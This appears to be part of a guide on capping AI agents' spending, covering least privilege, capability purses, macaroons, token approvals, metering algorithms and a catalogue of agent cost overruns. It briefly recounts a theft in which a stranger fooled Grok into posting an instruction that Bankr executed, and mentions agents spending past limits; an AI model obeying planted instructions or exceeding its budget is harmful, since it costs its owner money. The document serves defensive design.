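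The falling fraud rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because a higher limit also increases the total contactless spending by which fraud losses are divided. UK Finance's *Average contactless payment increases by almost 30 per cent* (2022) reports that the average payment rose from £11.86 in September 2021 to £15.30 in December. Christmas shopping may explain some of the rise, but many honest purchases that used to need a PIN had also become contactless. Those purchases would lower the rate even if thieves took as much as before.

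Total losses from contactless fraud did rise, by 19% to £41.5 million in 2023, according to the FCA's *Contactless Payment Limits* (2025), and by 8% to £46.8 million in 2025, according to Computer Weekly.

UK Finance reported that losses on lost and stolen cards rose from £77.2 million in 2021 to £100.2 million in 2022, the first full year of the £100 contactless limit. Much of that rise may be a return to normal, because losses were £94.8 million in 2019, before the pandemic kept people at home. The category also includes cash withdrawals and online purchases as well as contactless payments. The average loss per case rose only from £237 to £250, although the contactless limit had more than doubled.

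The consumer group Which? objected at the time that the pandemic had changed how people shopped, and that this would have affected card fraud more than the new limits did. That objection still seems right. The data support at most the conclusion that raising the limit to well above an ordinary purchase didn't cause fraud to run out of control. As a second safeguard, banks asked for a PIN after £300 of contactless spending or five payments in a row.

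The FCA's December 2025 decision, *Greater flexibility to be given for setting future contactless limits*, lets banks and payment firms with strong fraud controls set their own limits. The change removes both the single-payment cap and the cumulative one from 19 March 2026 (Retail Systems, *Contactless card limits scrapped*). Firms must still judge the risk to be low before allowing a payment without a PIN. A significant rise in fraud could indicate that a firm is going beyond what the rule allows, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

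Most banks are keeping the £100 contactless limit, and none that Which? asked had immediate plans to raise or remove it. They have little to gain, because 82% of contactless payments are below £25 and more than 90% are below £50, according to the FCA's *Quarterly Consultation* (2025). The same paper estimates, using deliberately pessimistic assumptions based on what happened in 2021, that limits of £150 per payment and £450 in total could increase fraud by up to £31.3 million a year. UK Finance members warned that a higher limit could encourage card theft, much as a larger balance makes a wallet more attractive to rob.

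An agent's owner has even better reasons than a bank to keep a fixed limit. Thompsett (2026), writing for Payment Expert, points out that the £100 limit had spared banks from judging the risk of each contactless payment. Most owners lack the fraud teams and years of customer data that help banks make that judgement. UK banks must also refund customers for unauthorised payments, but an owner whose agent pays in stablecoins usually has no such protection.

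### Caps that are too tight or too loose

A tight cap can put more money at risk. An agent with a $100 float and $120,000 of yearly spending needs more than three top-ups a day, and it can't make a single $400 payment. An owner who gets tired of this may turn on automatic top-ups or give the agent the login for the main account.

In the worked example, cutting the float from $1,477 to $100 reduces the expected loss by $344 a year. If the main account holds $50,000 and λ is still 0.5, sharing its login creates an expected loss of $25,000 a year. A 1.4% chance that the owner gives up on top-ups and shares the login would therefore cancel the benefit of the smaller float. This is a break-even point, not an estimate of how often people give up, but it is low enough to take the objection seriously. An owner who finds the top-ups tiresome should raise the float or move large purchases to approval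 before giving the agent any other access.

A loose cap, by contrast, may do very little if normal spending never approaches it. Before April 2020, British regulation allowed contactless payments of up to €50, or about £45, but the industry's own limit was £30, so the legal maximum made little difference at the till. For the agent in the example, a $10,000 float saves $346 a year in top-ups compared with a $1,477 float, but adds $2,131 in expected losses. If the alternative is access to the $50,000 account, though, a $10,000 cap reduces the worst-case loss by $40,000 and requires only one top-up a month.

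Some people may be willing to use an agent only if it has a limit. Anchorage Digital cites an Accenture survey in which 9% of consumers would let an agent act with full independence and 32% would let it act within defined boundaries. Survey answers may not match what people do with their own money, but the gap suggests that a cap can lead people to give an agent more useful work, even though it also blocks some.

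Wallet records can show the owner when a cap is badly set. Frequent refills, or payments that fail for lack of funds, suggest that the float is too small. If the balance never drops below $600 between refills, that $600 has been at risk without being used, and the owner can withdraw most of it without interrupting the agent.

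## Granting only the authority a task needs

A well-chosen float limits what an agent can lose from its own wallet. It doesn't limit what the agent can do with its other credentials, which may let it trade on an exchange account, charge a card or allow somebody else's program to take tokens later. The owner has to decide separately what each credential allows.

The usual rule is that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated this principle of least privilege in 1975, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, and Levchenko (2017) reproduces the passage in *Principles*, a set of slides for a university security course. The rule's main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error, but it also makes problems easier to trace. If only one of an owner's five agents can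 pay suppliers, a strange payment to a supplier must have come through that agent.

Saltzer and Schroeder also advise starting from no access and listing what to allow, because mistakes are then easier to notice. If an owner forgets to add a supplier to a list of approved payees, a payment fails and somebody complains. With a list of blocked payees, a payment to a scam address the owner forgot to add goes through and nothing looks wrong.

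### Permission and authority

In *Paradigm Regained*, a 2003 paper on access control, Miller and Shapiro find it unclear what Saltzer and Schroeder meant by "privilege" in their 1975 rule. The word could mean a program's permissions, which are the actions the system directly allows it to take, or its authority, which is everything it can bring about, including through other programs that respond to it. Miller and Shapiro think the difference is enormous.

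"Permission" and "authority" mean nearly the same thing in ordinary English, and people who work on access control still argue about them. On a mailing list, Nicol (2026, *Permity*) proposed replacing both words, and another member, Alan Karp, replied with an example. Only the administrator and the web server have permission to read the file that holds a site's home page, but every visitor has the authority to read its contents, because the server sends them to anyone who requests the page. Somebody who looked only at permissions might wrongly think it safe to keep a secret in that file.

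The same thing happens with money. Suppose an agent has no permission to send payments from a company's bank account, but it can add invoices to a queue, and an accounts program pays everything in it on Fridays. The agent then has the authority to send payments. Karp points out that authority also changes when the other program's behaviour changes. If an update to the accounts program removes a check on invoices, the agent can cause larger losses even though nobody has changed its settings.

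Miller and Shapiro describe two ways to put an upper bound on authority. The cautious method is to assume that the other programs may do anything they have permission to do, which in the example puts the whole bank account at risk. The other method is to take some programs' behaviour into account. If the accounts program will not pay more than $2,000 a week from the agent's invoices, the bound falls to $2,000 a week, but it depends on that program working correctly. An owner calculating exposure should probably use the cautious figure for any program that nobody has checked.

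How a program receives its instructions also affects how much authority it needs. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that can copy a file. `cp` receives two file names as text and has to open the files itself, so it needs access to every file the user might name. With `cat`, the user's shell can open the two files first and pass them along, so `cat` could copy the file without access to anything else. An agent that receives a supplier's name and the key to the main account is like `cp`. An owner could instead give it the right to make one payment to one supplier.

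### Exchange keys that can trade but not withdraw

Trading software connects to an exchange with an API key, a credential that identifies the customer's account and determines what the software may do there. Exchanges commonly let customers create keys that can trade but can't withdraw funds. This looks like a good use of least privilege, because a trading program doesn't need to withdraw funds.

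But a trade can also move money to someone else. Suppose a thief buys 100 units of an obscure token at $1 each, then uses a stolen key to make the victim's account buy them at $10 each. The victim pays $1,000 for tokens worth $100, and the thief makes $900 without withdrawing anything from the victim's account.

On 7 March 2018, thieves tried on a large scale to steal from customers of the exchange Binance by trading through their accounts. According to Binance (2018), the thieves had been collecting customers' logins since early January, mostly through fake sites whose addresses differed from the real one by two dots beneath the letters. They created a trading key for each account and then waited. Within two minutes on 7 March, they used the keys to place many orders for a thinly traded coin called VIA, paying with the victims' bitcoin. The price jumped, and the thieves sold VIA at the top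 from 31 accounts they had prepared.

The thieves tried to withdraw the bitcoin at once, but Binance's automatic risk system had already halted all withdrawals. Binance also froze the VIA they had deposited. It announced that nobody had stolen any funds, which was true only in the sense that the thieves withdrew nothing. Some of the victims' orders had bought coins at inflated prices from people unconnected with the theft, and Binance said it couldn't reverse those trades. Fortune's *This Crypto Exchange Is Offering a $250,000 Bounty for Hacker Tip-Offs* (2018) reports that Binance then offered a reward for information leading to the thieves' arrest.

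Unlike the Binance thieves, who had full logins and made the keys themselves, thieves in 2022 used keys that customers had created for 3Commas, a service that runs trading bots on its customers' exchange accounts. The Block's *FTX API keys connected to 3Commas confirmed to have been exploited* (2022) describes unauthorised trades of the DMG token on the exchange FTX that October. 3Commas blamed phishing and said the keys hadn't come from its platform. FTX's chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, promised the victims up to $6 million as a "one-time thing", according to The Block's *FTX will compensate phishing victims up to $6 million, says Sam Bankman-Fried* (2022).

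In late December an anonymous Twitter user published 100,000 API keys, and the chief executive of 3Commas confirmed that they came from its service. By then a group of traders had put their losses at about $22 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Crypto trading service 3Commas confirms massive API key leak from hack* (2022). The leak makes phishing a less convincing explanation for all the losses, though it doesn't prove that the October thieves got their keys from the same source.

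Forbidding withdrawals is still worthwhile because it forces a thief to go through a market, where other traders may take part of the money, and it gave Binance time to act. But the owner should treat everything in the account as exposed. A price limit on each order would help, and so would restricting the key to a few heavily traded markets, since the Binance thieves picked VIA for its low liquidity.

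### A purse with $50 in it

An owner can avoid some of these problems by giving the agent a capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it. Mark Miller, Chip Morningstar and Bill Frantz showed how to implement money using capabilities in *Capability-based Financial Instruments* (2000). A program called a mint creates a currency and issues purses, each of which holds a balance. Drossopoulou and Noble reprint a 20-line version in *The Need for Capability Policies* (2013), written in E, a programming language built around capabilities.

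Suppose an owner has a purse with $1,000 in it and wants an agent to spend no more than $50:

1. The owner asks the $1,000 purse for a new, empty purse in the same currency.
2. The owner tells the new purse to take $50 from the old one. The old purse supplies a withdrawal function in a sealed container that only purses from the same mint can open. The function accepts any amount from zero up to the purse's balance, so the transfer succeeds, leaving $950 in the old purse.
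3. The owner gives the agent a reference to the $50 purse and to no other.
4. To buy something for $12, the agent creates another empty purse, moves $12 into it and gives it to the seller. The seller moves the $12 into a purse of its own.

If the agent tries to move $60, the withdrawal function rejects the amount before any balance changes. The agent also can't reach the owner's $950, because it has no reference to the purse that holds it and can't forge one. The agent's $50 balance is itself the cap, so nobody has to write a separate rule that checks each payment against it.

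A purse would also have kept strangers from adding to Lobstar Wilde's holdings. One of the six policies that Drossopoulou and Noble list for the purse is that nobody can affect the balance of a purse they don't have, so strangers would have needed a reference to the agent's purse to add tokens.

If an agent has to receive money, its owner can let it do so without letting it spend what comes in. In *Capability-based financial instruments*, Van Cutsem (2024) shows how to split an object into facets, which are separate references that each offer only some of its functions. His example is a shared log that one program can write to and another can only read. Similarly, an agent that collects payments could hold a facet that accepts deposits, while the owner keeps the facet that allows withdrawals.

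The mint needs more protection than any purse, because whoever holds it can create new money. Drossopoulou and Noble warn that a programmer could easily give it away. In another version of the program, a harmless-looking function that reported which mint a purse came from would let every purse holder create money. The rules that protect the currency are scattered through the code, so it is difficult to tell what the program guarantees, and a purse's owner has to rely on someone having reviewed its code.

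Programmers still use the purse design. Spritely Institute's *Simple Mint* documents a current version, and Van Cutsem describes software from the company Agoric that runs a descendant of it on a blockchain. Most agents, though, pay in dollars or stablecoins, which aren't held in such purses. The nearest equivalent is a wallet with its own key, no automatic top-ups and no token approvals. It limits the loss in nearly the same way, except that strangers can send money to it.

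### Limiting time and number of uses

A purse limits an agent's spending to the money in it, but many other capabilities have no such limit. An agent with a reference to a search service that charges 2 cents a query can keep spending for as long as the reference works. Szabo argues in *Scarce Objects* (2004) that a capability with unlimited duration and uses still grants more than least authority allows. No task needs infinite resources, so a reference should be "finite in every dimension".

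His remedy is to require tickets that work once or a fixed number of times. The service's owner limits how much each use may consume, how many uses a ticket allows, and how many tickets exist. An issuer signs each ticket, and when somebody uses or transfers one, its number goes on a list of cancelled tickets so nobody can use it again. With a ticket for 500 queries, the agent in the example could spend at most $10. An expiry date would also stop a thief from using a forgotten ticket a year later.

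Szabo treats this as something basic capabilities can't do, which seems too strong. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), show how to make access revocable by placing a small forwarding program between the user and the resource. The owner gives the agent a reference to the forwarder and keeps a second reference that can shut the forwarder off. This also cuts off any access the agent has shared with other programs. A forwarder could also count queries and stop after 500.

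Tickets are more useful when the buyer, the seller and the issuer run separate computers and don't trust one another. But everyone who accepts a ticket must still check the same list. If the list is unavailable, the seller must either turn the agent away or risk accepting a used ticket. Szabo was describing software he hoped somebody would build, so his paper doesn't show how well the design works in practice.

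### Macaroons

An agent often needs to pass part of its authority to another agent, such as one it hires to look up prices. Asking the issuer for a new credential each time would be slow. In *Macaroons* (2014), Arnar Birgisson and colleagues describe a token whose authority any holder can narrow, or attenuate, without contacting the issuer.

A macaroon uses a keyed hash, or HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can calculate the code, but nobody can practically work backwards from the code to the key. The issuer keeps a secret key k and gives each token an identifier, id. The token's first signature is:

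s₀ = HMAC(k, id)

To add a condition c₁, the holder uses the existing signature as the key for the next one:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁)

The holder then passes on the identifier, the condition and s₁, but not s₀. Further conditions are added the same way, so the second gives s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂).

Suppose an owner has a token for a data shop, adds the conditions "no purchase above $1" and "expires at 6 p.m. on Friday", and gives the token to an agent. The agent adds "weather data only" and passes it to a helper. When the helper makes a request, the shop uses its secret key to recalculate the chain of signatures and compares the result with the signature on the token. It also checks that the request meets all three conditions. If the helper deletes "weather data only", the signature won't match. To repair it, the helper would need the signature from before the agent added that condition, which it never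 received and can't work out from the one it has.

The same method can require approval from somebody else. A condition can make the token valid only with proof from another service, so an owner could require a fresh confirmation from their phone for any purchase above $50.

Narrowing a token doesn't help if the program also has a broader one. An agent that keeps the owner's original token in a file can use that instead, and so can anyone who breaks into the agent. A thief who steals the narrow token can still use it within its conditions. Signatures also don't track total spending. If a token has a total limit of $50, a hundred separate $50 purchases would each look valid, so the shop needs a shared record of what has already been spent with the token.

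### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy, a programmer who worked on capability systems, described another problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A company's computer had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write to the directory where it recorded usage statistics, which also held the company's billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to save debugging output, and one user gave it the name of the billing file. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

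The compiler was a deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of somebody else. It was a "confused deputy" because the user supplied the file name while the compiler supplied the right to write to the file. Miller and colleagues argue that capabilities avoid this by keeping the name and the right together. With capabilities, the user would have had to give the compiler a reference that allowed writing to the billing file, and the user didn't have one.

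An agent that reads messages from strangers is in a similar position to the compiler. A web page, invoice or social media post can supply a payment address, which the agent has permission to pay. The Grok and Bankr theft involved two deputies in a row. Grok posted a stranger's instruction, and Bankr carried it out because it came from Grok's account. The stranger had permission only to post messages and send tokens, but had the authority to move money out of Grok's wallet.

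A better check at Bankr might not have been enough, because the instruction did come from the account that controlled the wallet. The stranger had fooled Grok. A safer design would have given Grok's account no power to make transfers, because nobody had asked for that power. No account should gain the power to spend because a stranger sends it something, as Grok's did with the membership token. Bankr also lost its block on Grok's replies in a rewrite, which illustrates Karp's point that authority can grow when a program's behaviour changes.

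Capabilities don't stop someone from persuading an agent to misuse authority it needs. If an agent has a $50 purse and can choose its own suppliers, someone can still trick it into paying a fake one, but it can't lose more than $50.

### Unlimited token approvals

Many blockchain services can't take payment until the customer grants a token approval, which tells the token's contract how much the service may take. The approval lasts until the service uses it up or the customer cancels it. To avoid asking again, many services request an unlimited approval, which covers all of that token in the account and any that arrives later.

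Suppose an agent exchanges $20 of USDC through a service that requires unlimited approval, then never uses the service again. Six months later, the owner deposits $5,000 of USDC in the agent's wallet. If somebody then finds a flaw in the service's contract, they may be able to make the contract use the old approval to take the $5,000. The contract becomes another confused deputy. The thief doesn't need the agent's key, and a limit on what the agent signs won't prevent the theft because the agent signs no new payment.

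In *Penny Wise and Pound Foolish* (2022), Dabao Wang and colleagues found that 60% of the 25.4 million approvals on Ethereum up to July 2021 were unlimited. They judged 22% of users to be at high risk of having approved tokens stolen. Of the 22 applications and 9 wallets they tested, all the applications asked for unlimited approval, and only 5 of the 31 products let users change the amount. Just 0.2% of users followed what the researchers considered good practice, which was to approve only the amount they needed and spend it promptly. Some wallets have since made the amount easier to edit, so the figures may be better today.

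People accept unlimited approvals partly to avoid another confirmation screen. An extra step is no burden for an agent, so the main cost of an exact approval is the network fee. The earlier agent spends $329 a day from a $1,477 float. If all its spending goes through one contract and each approval costs 5 cents, approving $329 every morning costs about $18 a year.

On average, the wallet holds about $739. With daily approvals, a flaw in the contract would expose only about $165 of that, because the agent uses up each approval during the day. The approvals therefore protect about $574 and are worth their cost if the contract has more than about a 3% chance of being robbed each year. For an account that always holds $50,000, the threshold is about 0.04%. Keeping a small float already removes most of the danger, so exact approvals matter most for accounts with much more money than the agent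 needs. In either case, the owner should cancel an approval once the agent has finished with the service.

### Keys for Ethereum staking

Ethereum's staking system shows how restricting a key can protect a large balance. People who help run the network deposit at least 32 ETH for each validator, a program that votes on new blocks. The validator signs its votes with a key that has to stay online. The deposit can go only to a separate withdrawal address, whose key the owner can keep offline.

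A thief who breaks into the validator gets the signing key but can't send the deposit to an address of their choice. They could use the key to make the validator leave the network, but the deposit would then go to the owner's withdrawal address. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder recommended separating keys in this way so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to compromise what the keys protect.

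The thief can still destroy some of the deposit. If a validator signs two contradictory votes, the network takes part of its deposit and removes it, a penalty known as slashing. For an isolated case the loss is now well under 1 ETH. The penalty grows when the network slashes many validators within about 18 days of one another, and the largest part of it is roughly:

deposit × 3 × share of all staked ETH that was slashed

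A validator with 32 ETH loses about 0.96 ETH if the share is 1%, and everything if the share reaches a third. Losses are therefore much larger when many validators fail together, which matters to an operator who runs hundreds of them on the same software. An operator can also cause the penalty without any theft, by running one key on two machines as a backup.

A thief who controls the validator can also redirect the transaction fees from any block it produces, or demand a ransom in return for not triggering a penalty. These losses are usually much smaller than the deposit.

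Separating a validator's online voting key from its withdrawal key works better than a trade-only exchange key, because a trade pays whoever is on the other side, while a validator's votes can't pay the deposit to anybody. When assessing a restricted key, an owner should look for any action that pays somebody a thief could choose, whatever the exchange or wallet calls that action. A thief can still empty an account with a key that can't withdraw but can buy gift cards or hire contractors. The owner also has to protect the withdrawal key, because losing it could make the deposit permanently inaccessible.

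### Tasks that can't be scoped in advance

The most serious practical objection to least authority is that owners use agents for tasks whose steps they can't predict. Someone who asks an agent to plan a trip doesn't know which airline it will choose. If the permissions are too narrow, the agent stops halfway, and if they allow for every possibility, they barely limit what it can do.

In *The Structure of Authority*, Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro (2004) argue that least authority has to include enough authority to finish the job. They acknowledge that a fixed set of permissions forces people to trade safety for usefulness, and that adding permissions one at a time can produce a stream of annoying security prompts. They propose granting the right amount of authority at the right time, while the work is under way. A file-opening window already does something like this, since a person's choice of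 document can also give the program permission to read it.

An owner can treat an agent's choices in the same way. Suppose the budget for the trip is $1,000:

| Stage | What the agent receives | Most it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | $5 for paid data lookups | $5 |
| Booking | The right to pay one airline $420, once, within an hour | $420 |
| Travelling | $100 for local transport, until Sunday | $100 |

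The owner's only decision is to pick a flight from the agent's shortlist, which gives the agent the right to pay for that flight. The agent can lose at most $420 at any one stage and $525 over the whole trip. If it had received the full budget at the start, a hostile web page could have taken $1,000 during the first search. Payment systems have tools for granting this kind of limited authority, including session keys and mandates.

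Having a person choose whom an agent can pay works only when someone is available to choose. An agent that buys data overnight has to pick its own suppliers, so nobody can list the payees in advance. The owner can still limit the amount, the duration and the kinds of action. An agent with $20 to use until morning, no card and no token approvals can search freely for suppliers and lose at most $20.

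Some owners will want a second program to grant extra permissions automatically when the agent asks for them. This avoids the delay of asking a person, but if the program approves every request, it doesn't reduce the agent's authority. By Miller and Shapiro's definition, an agent that can get $500 by asking already has authority over the $500. The program limits the loss only if it refuses some requests, using a rule that doesn't depend on what the agent says. A fixed budget for extra permissions, like the one Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose, is such a rule. If the program can grant at most $100 a day without asking a person, then whatever reasons it gives, an agent that starts with $20 can lose at most $120 on the first day without a person's approval.

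## Computing and metering a spending limit

An agent with a spending limit of $500 a day may still be able to spend $1,000 in ten minutes, depending on how the software adds up payments and whether it counts pending ones.

### Four ways to count

The simplest rule is a cap on each payment. The software compares each amount with the cap and keeps no record, so the total has no bound, as in the earlier example. Three other methods limit the total:

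- Calendar-day cap: the software keeps a running total and sets it to zero at midnight. It approves a payment if the total, including that payment, is no more than $500.
- Rolling 24-hour sum: the software records the time and amount of every payment. Before it approves a new one, it adds up everything from the past 24 hours and checks that the new payment fits within $500.
- Token bucket: the agent has an allowance that refills continuously up to a maximum. The "tokens" are units of allowance and have nothing to do with cryptocurrency.

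The formula for the bucket is:

available = min(C, a + rΔt)

Here a is the allowance left after the last payment, Δt is the time since then, r is the refill rate, and C is the most the bucket can hold. If the new payment is within the current allowance, the software subtracts it and stores the remainder as the new a. With C = $500 and r = $500 a day, an agent that spends $500 at noon has $125 available at 6 p.m. If it keeps spending the allowance as it refills, it will have spent $1,000 by noon the next day.

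The last column below uses the earlier weekend example, from 9 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday.

| Method, at $500 a day | Most in a few minutes | Most in 24 hours | Most over the weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 cap per payment only | The whole balance | The whole balance | The whole balance |
| Calendar-day cap | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Rolling 24-hour sum | $500 | $500 | $1,500 |
| Token bucket, C = $500 | About $500 | $1,000 | $1,750 |

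A $500 daily cap that resets at midnight allows an agent to spend $1,000 in a few minutes, half just before midnight and half just after. An attacker who knows about the reset can wait for it. The software may also use a different time zone from the owner's. Anthropic supplies companies with a gateway that meters their use of its Claude models, and the gateway's daily caps reset at 00:00 UTC, which is 7 or 8 p.m. in New York.

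The rolling sum limits spending to $500 in every 24-hour period, but an agent that makes one $500 purchase at noon can't buy anything else until noon the next day. With the bucket, it could make a 40-cent purchase after about 70 seconds. The rolling sum also requires a record of every payment from the past day, while the bucket requires only the allowance remaining at the last update and the time of that update.

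An owner can get the stricter bound from a bucket by choosing C and r so that a full bucket plus a day's refill comes to $500. With C = $100 and r = $400 a day, an agent can lose at most about $117 if someone stops it within an hour. It could lose $500 in that hour under the rolling sum and $1,000 under a calendar cap. However, the bucket blocks any payment above $100. A bucket seems the best choice for an agent that makes many small purchases and sends the large ones to a person.

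A daily limit of $500 would still let an agent lose $15,000 while its owner is away for 30 days. Circle lets owners cap an agent wallet's USDC transfers per payment, day, week and month, over a rolling window. The example in its documentation sets these caps at $100, $500, $2,000 and $5,000, so the monthly cap would limit the month's loss to $5,000.

An owner who sets several rules should check how the software combines them. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a protocol that approves an agent's payment if any one of the agent's policies allows it, so adding a stricter policy beside a loose one changes nothing. By contrast, Anthropic's gateway by default gives a developer who belongs to several groups the lowest of those groups' caps.

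The software also has to keep its running total in permanent storage. If the total is only in memory, a restart resets it to zero, and an agent that can crash the meter can spend another $500 after each crash.

### Check, reserve, pay, settle

Suppose an agent with a $500 limit requests two $300 purchases at the same moment. If the software checks both before it records either, each one fits and $600 goes out. To prevent this, the software sets money aside before it pays:

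1. Check that the amount spent, the amount already reserved and the new payment together fit within the limit.
2. Reserve the most that the new payment could cost.
3. Sign the payment and send it.
4. Settle: replace the reservation with the amount actually paid, or release it if the payment can no longer go out.

The check and the reservation must happen as one operation, so that the software can't handle another request in between.

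When two requests compete for the same allowance, the ledger in *Provable Authority* (2026) grants one a reservation and rejects the other. *APEX* (2026), a payment system for agents that buy access to online services, calculates the day's spending from records marked "settled" or "consumed". A total based only on those records omits pending payments, so it has to be combined with reservations.

Releasing a reservation too early causes the same overspending. *TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a hotel for $200. The payment provider doesn't reply in time, so the business pauses the agent. The payment may still be pending, or it may have gone through and only the reply was lost. A timeout, a stopped agent or a cancellation request doesn't show which happened, so the $200 should stay reserved until the provider confirms a final result.

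Even an explicit failure message can be wrong. In x402, a seller often relies on a facilitator, a service that checks the buyer's payment and submits it to the blockchain. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) points out that a facilitator with a short timeout can report a failed settlement while the transaction is still pending and may yet confirm. If the agent's wallet then released the $300 reserved for the first payment and the agent bought the same data elsewhere, both payments could go through.

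Nandi and colleagues built a service that records each payment permanently before sending it, so that a retry after a crash can't send it twice. They tested it on 864 sequences of events, some with lost replies, abandoned payments or database restarts. It resolved 768 and correctly left 96 open. In another test, clients sent 24 requests across eight cases, many invalid or repeated, and the service made only eight attempts to collect money. When several workers ran at once, the service could read the provider's replies out of order and record conflicting results. Nandi and colleagues fixed this by making each read and the matching update a single operation. The tests used a simulated provider, so they don't show how reliably a real one reports final results.

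Wang's protocol is stricter about releasing reservations. Once a signed payment has left the signing software, it keeps the reservation because the agent could still broadcast the payment. A payment that never goes through therefore still uses up part of the limit. An owner could get the allowance back sooner by giving every signed payment a short expiry, such as ten minutes, and releasing the reservation once the expiry has passed and the ledger shows no payment.

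A short expiry also prevents an agent from hoarding signed payments. Without one, an agent could collect $500 of signed payments every day for a week and then send all $3,500 in one minute, without ever having exceeded its daily limit.

### Errors in the total

**Split payments.** With a $50 approval threshold and a $500 daily limit, an agent can make ten payments of $49 without approval. In the earlier example, purchases below the threshold came to about $128 a day. A separate limit of $150 a day on unapproved payments would cover most days' purchases and reduce the amount an attacker could take through split payments from $500 to $150 a day. A limit on each payee would help less, because an attacker can use several addresses.

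**Fees.** An agent that makes 1,250 purchases of 40 cents reaches a $500 limit, but a 5-cent network fee on each adds $62.50. Blockchain fees are easy to miss because the agent may pay them in a different currency. Even a failed transaction can incur one. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) avoids the problem by counting the maximum charge for each payment instead of the price. In its worked example, the agent pays through instructions that each have their own spending limit, such as single-use virtual cards. The provider must keep all charges under an instruction, including fees and retries, within that limit. The meter adds up these limits, so an unexpected fee can't push the total over the budget.

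**Refunds.** Adding refunds to the agent's balance without subtracting them from its spending total is safer than restoring its allowance. Otherwise, a dishonest seller could send a $500 refund, wait for the meter to restore that much allowance, and then reverse the refund, which would let the agent spend past its limit. The drawback is that an agent that cancels a $400 hotel booking may have to wait until the next day to book another.

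If software records refunds as negative payments and lets the agent enter the amount, the agent could increase its own budget by entering a negative number. An early version of *Concordat* (2026), a programming library for agents, accepted negative amounts when one agent passed part of its budget to another, so an agent that gave away minus $100 increased its own budget by $100. The next version rejected negative amounts.

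**Several chains or currencies.** Wang's protocol keeps a separate total for each token on each blockchain and doesn't convert between them, so three limits of $500 allow $1,500 in total. Circle's command also sets limits for one wallet address on one chain at a time, so an owner with wallets on several chains should assume that the total limit is the sum of the individual limits. Dividing $500 among three wallets keeps the total at $500, but the agent may run short on one chain while money is unused on another. A single meter that converts all spending to dollars avoids this problem if its price data is reliable.

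**Unreliable prices.** If a price feed values a one-cent token at a tenth of a cent, a $500 limit lets the agent send $5,000 worth. Anyone who can push down the price of a thinly traded token for a few minutes can therefore raise the agent's limit. The meter could use the highest price from the past week, so that a sudden fall wouldn't raise the limit, or it could limit the number of tokens. Lobstar Wilde's usual gift was roughly 60,000 LOBSTAR at half a cent each. A limit of 100,000 tokens a day would have blocked the transfer of 52 million without needing a price. Wang's protocol refuses automatic approval for any token that has no limit stated in a policy, which covers tokens the owner hasn't thought about.

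A second key or an old card number lets the agent spend without adding to the metered total. Nandi and colleagues compared two histories, one with a hidden payment and one without, that produced identical reports. No check based only on those reports could tell the histories apart, so the owner has to block other ways to pay rather than rely on the records to reveal them.

### When the price arrives after the purchase

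An agent knows the amount of most payments before it approves them, but not the cost of a call to a language model. Providers charge by the token, a chunk of text a few characters long, and nobody knows how many tokens a reply will contain until the model finishes writing it. Cloud services that charge by use have the same problem.

Anthropic's gateway checks a developer's total spending against the cap before each request and adds the request's cost after the reply. If a developer is $1 below the cap and starts 50 requests at once, all 50 can pass the check. If each costs $2, the developer ends up $99 over the cap. When a developer cancels a reply halfway, the gateway charges an estimate based on the text already sent, so cancelled replies still count toward the cap.

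Two of the gateway's settings could surprise an owner. If its database doesn't respond within two seconds, the gateway lets requests through unless the company has configured it to block them. And a cap for the whole organisation applies to each developer separately, so a cap of $500 a month lets 100 developers spend a total of $50,000 a month.

### A catalogue of 63 overruns

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) gives the fullest public record of overspending by agents. Khan chose 21 open-source agent projects on GitHub that had at least 1,000 stars, a measure of popularity, and either offered a budget setting or had a report of runaway costs. He searched their issue reports for terms such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop", and kept 110 of 167 candidates. He classed 63 as confirmed overruns between 2023 and 2026. The other 47 were mostly requests for budget controls and maintainers' admissions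 that their project had none.

Khan sorted all 110 entries by cause, without giving a separate breakdown for the 63 overruns:

| Cause | Entries |
|---|---|
| Repeating a failed step | 27 |
| Costs missing or wrong in the records | 22 |
| Conversation or prompt growing out of control | 13 |
| Stored data growing out of control | 13 |
| No working budget control | 12 |
| Sub-agents multiplying the spending | 11 |
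| Provider settings silently ignored | 6 |
| Images and other media inflating the cost | 6 |

Retry loops are the most common cause, but the exact counts are uncertain. When a second person sorted the entries, the two readers agreed only moderately on the cause (0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed much more (0.84) on whether an entry was a fault report, a feature request or something else.

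In the largest loss reported in the catalogue, one user lost about $2,150, which is most of the catalogue's total. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which had got stuck repeatedly compressing its own conversation. A thief ran up $82,314 in charges with a stolen Gemini key, so losses can be far larger than $2,150.

The catalogue shows the same failures recurring in projects built by different people. It can't show how often they happen, because Khan searched for projects and reports that mentioned them and had no count of the agents that ran without trouble. Companies that lose money may also choose not to disclose it. As a partial check, Khan took 20 popular agent projects without filtering for cost problems and found relevant reports in 12. However, this is a share of projects, not of agents or users, and only one person classified the reports.

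### Sub-agents that share a budget

Khan also tested three sub-agents drawing on one budget at the same time. The cap was $0.0006, and each sub-agent made one $0.00023 call to a language model. Two calls would fit under the cap, but three would cost $0.00069.

In the careless version, each of the three sub-agents checked the shared total before its call and recorded the cost afterwards. All three saw an untouched budget and made their calls, and the total exceeded the cap in all 30 runs. Khan compared this with three disciplined designs, one of them with two different caps, and none exceeded its cap in any run.

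| Design | Cap | Calls allowed | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared total, no lock | $0.00060 | 3 of 3 | $0.00069 |
| Locked counter in Python | $0.00060 | 1 of 3 | $0.00023 |
| Budget split three ways in Rust | $0.00060 | 0 of 3 | $0 |
| Budget split three ways in Rust | $0.00100 | 3 of 3 | $0.00069 |
| Locked counter in Rust, with a shorter prompt | $0.00060 | 1 of 3 | $0.00001 |

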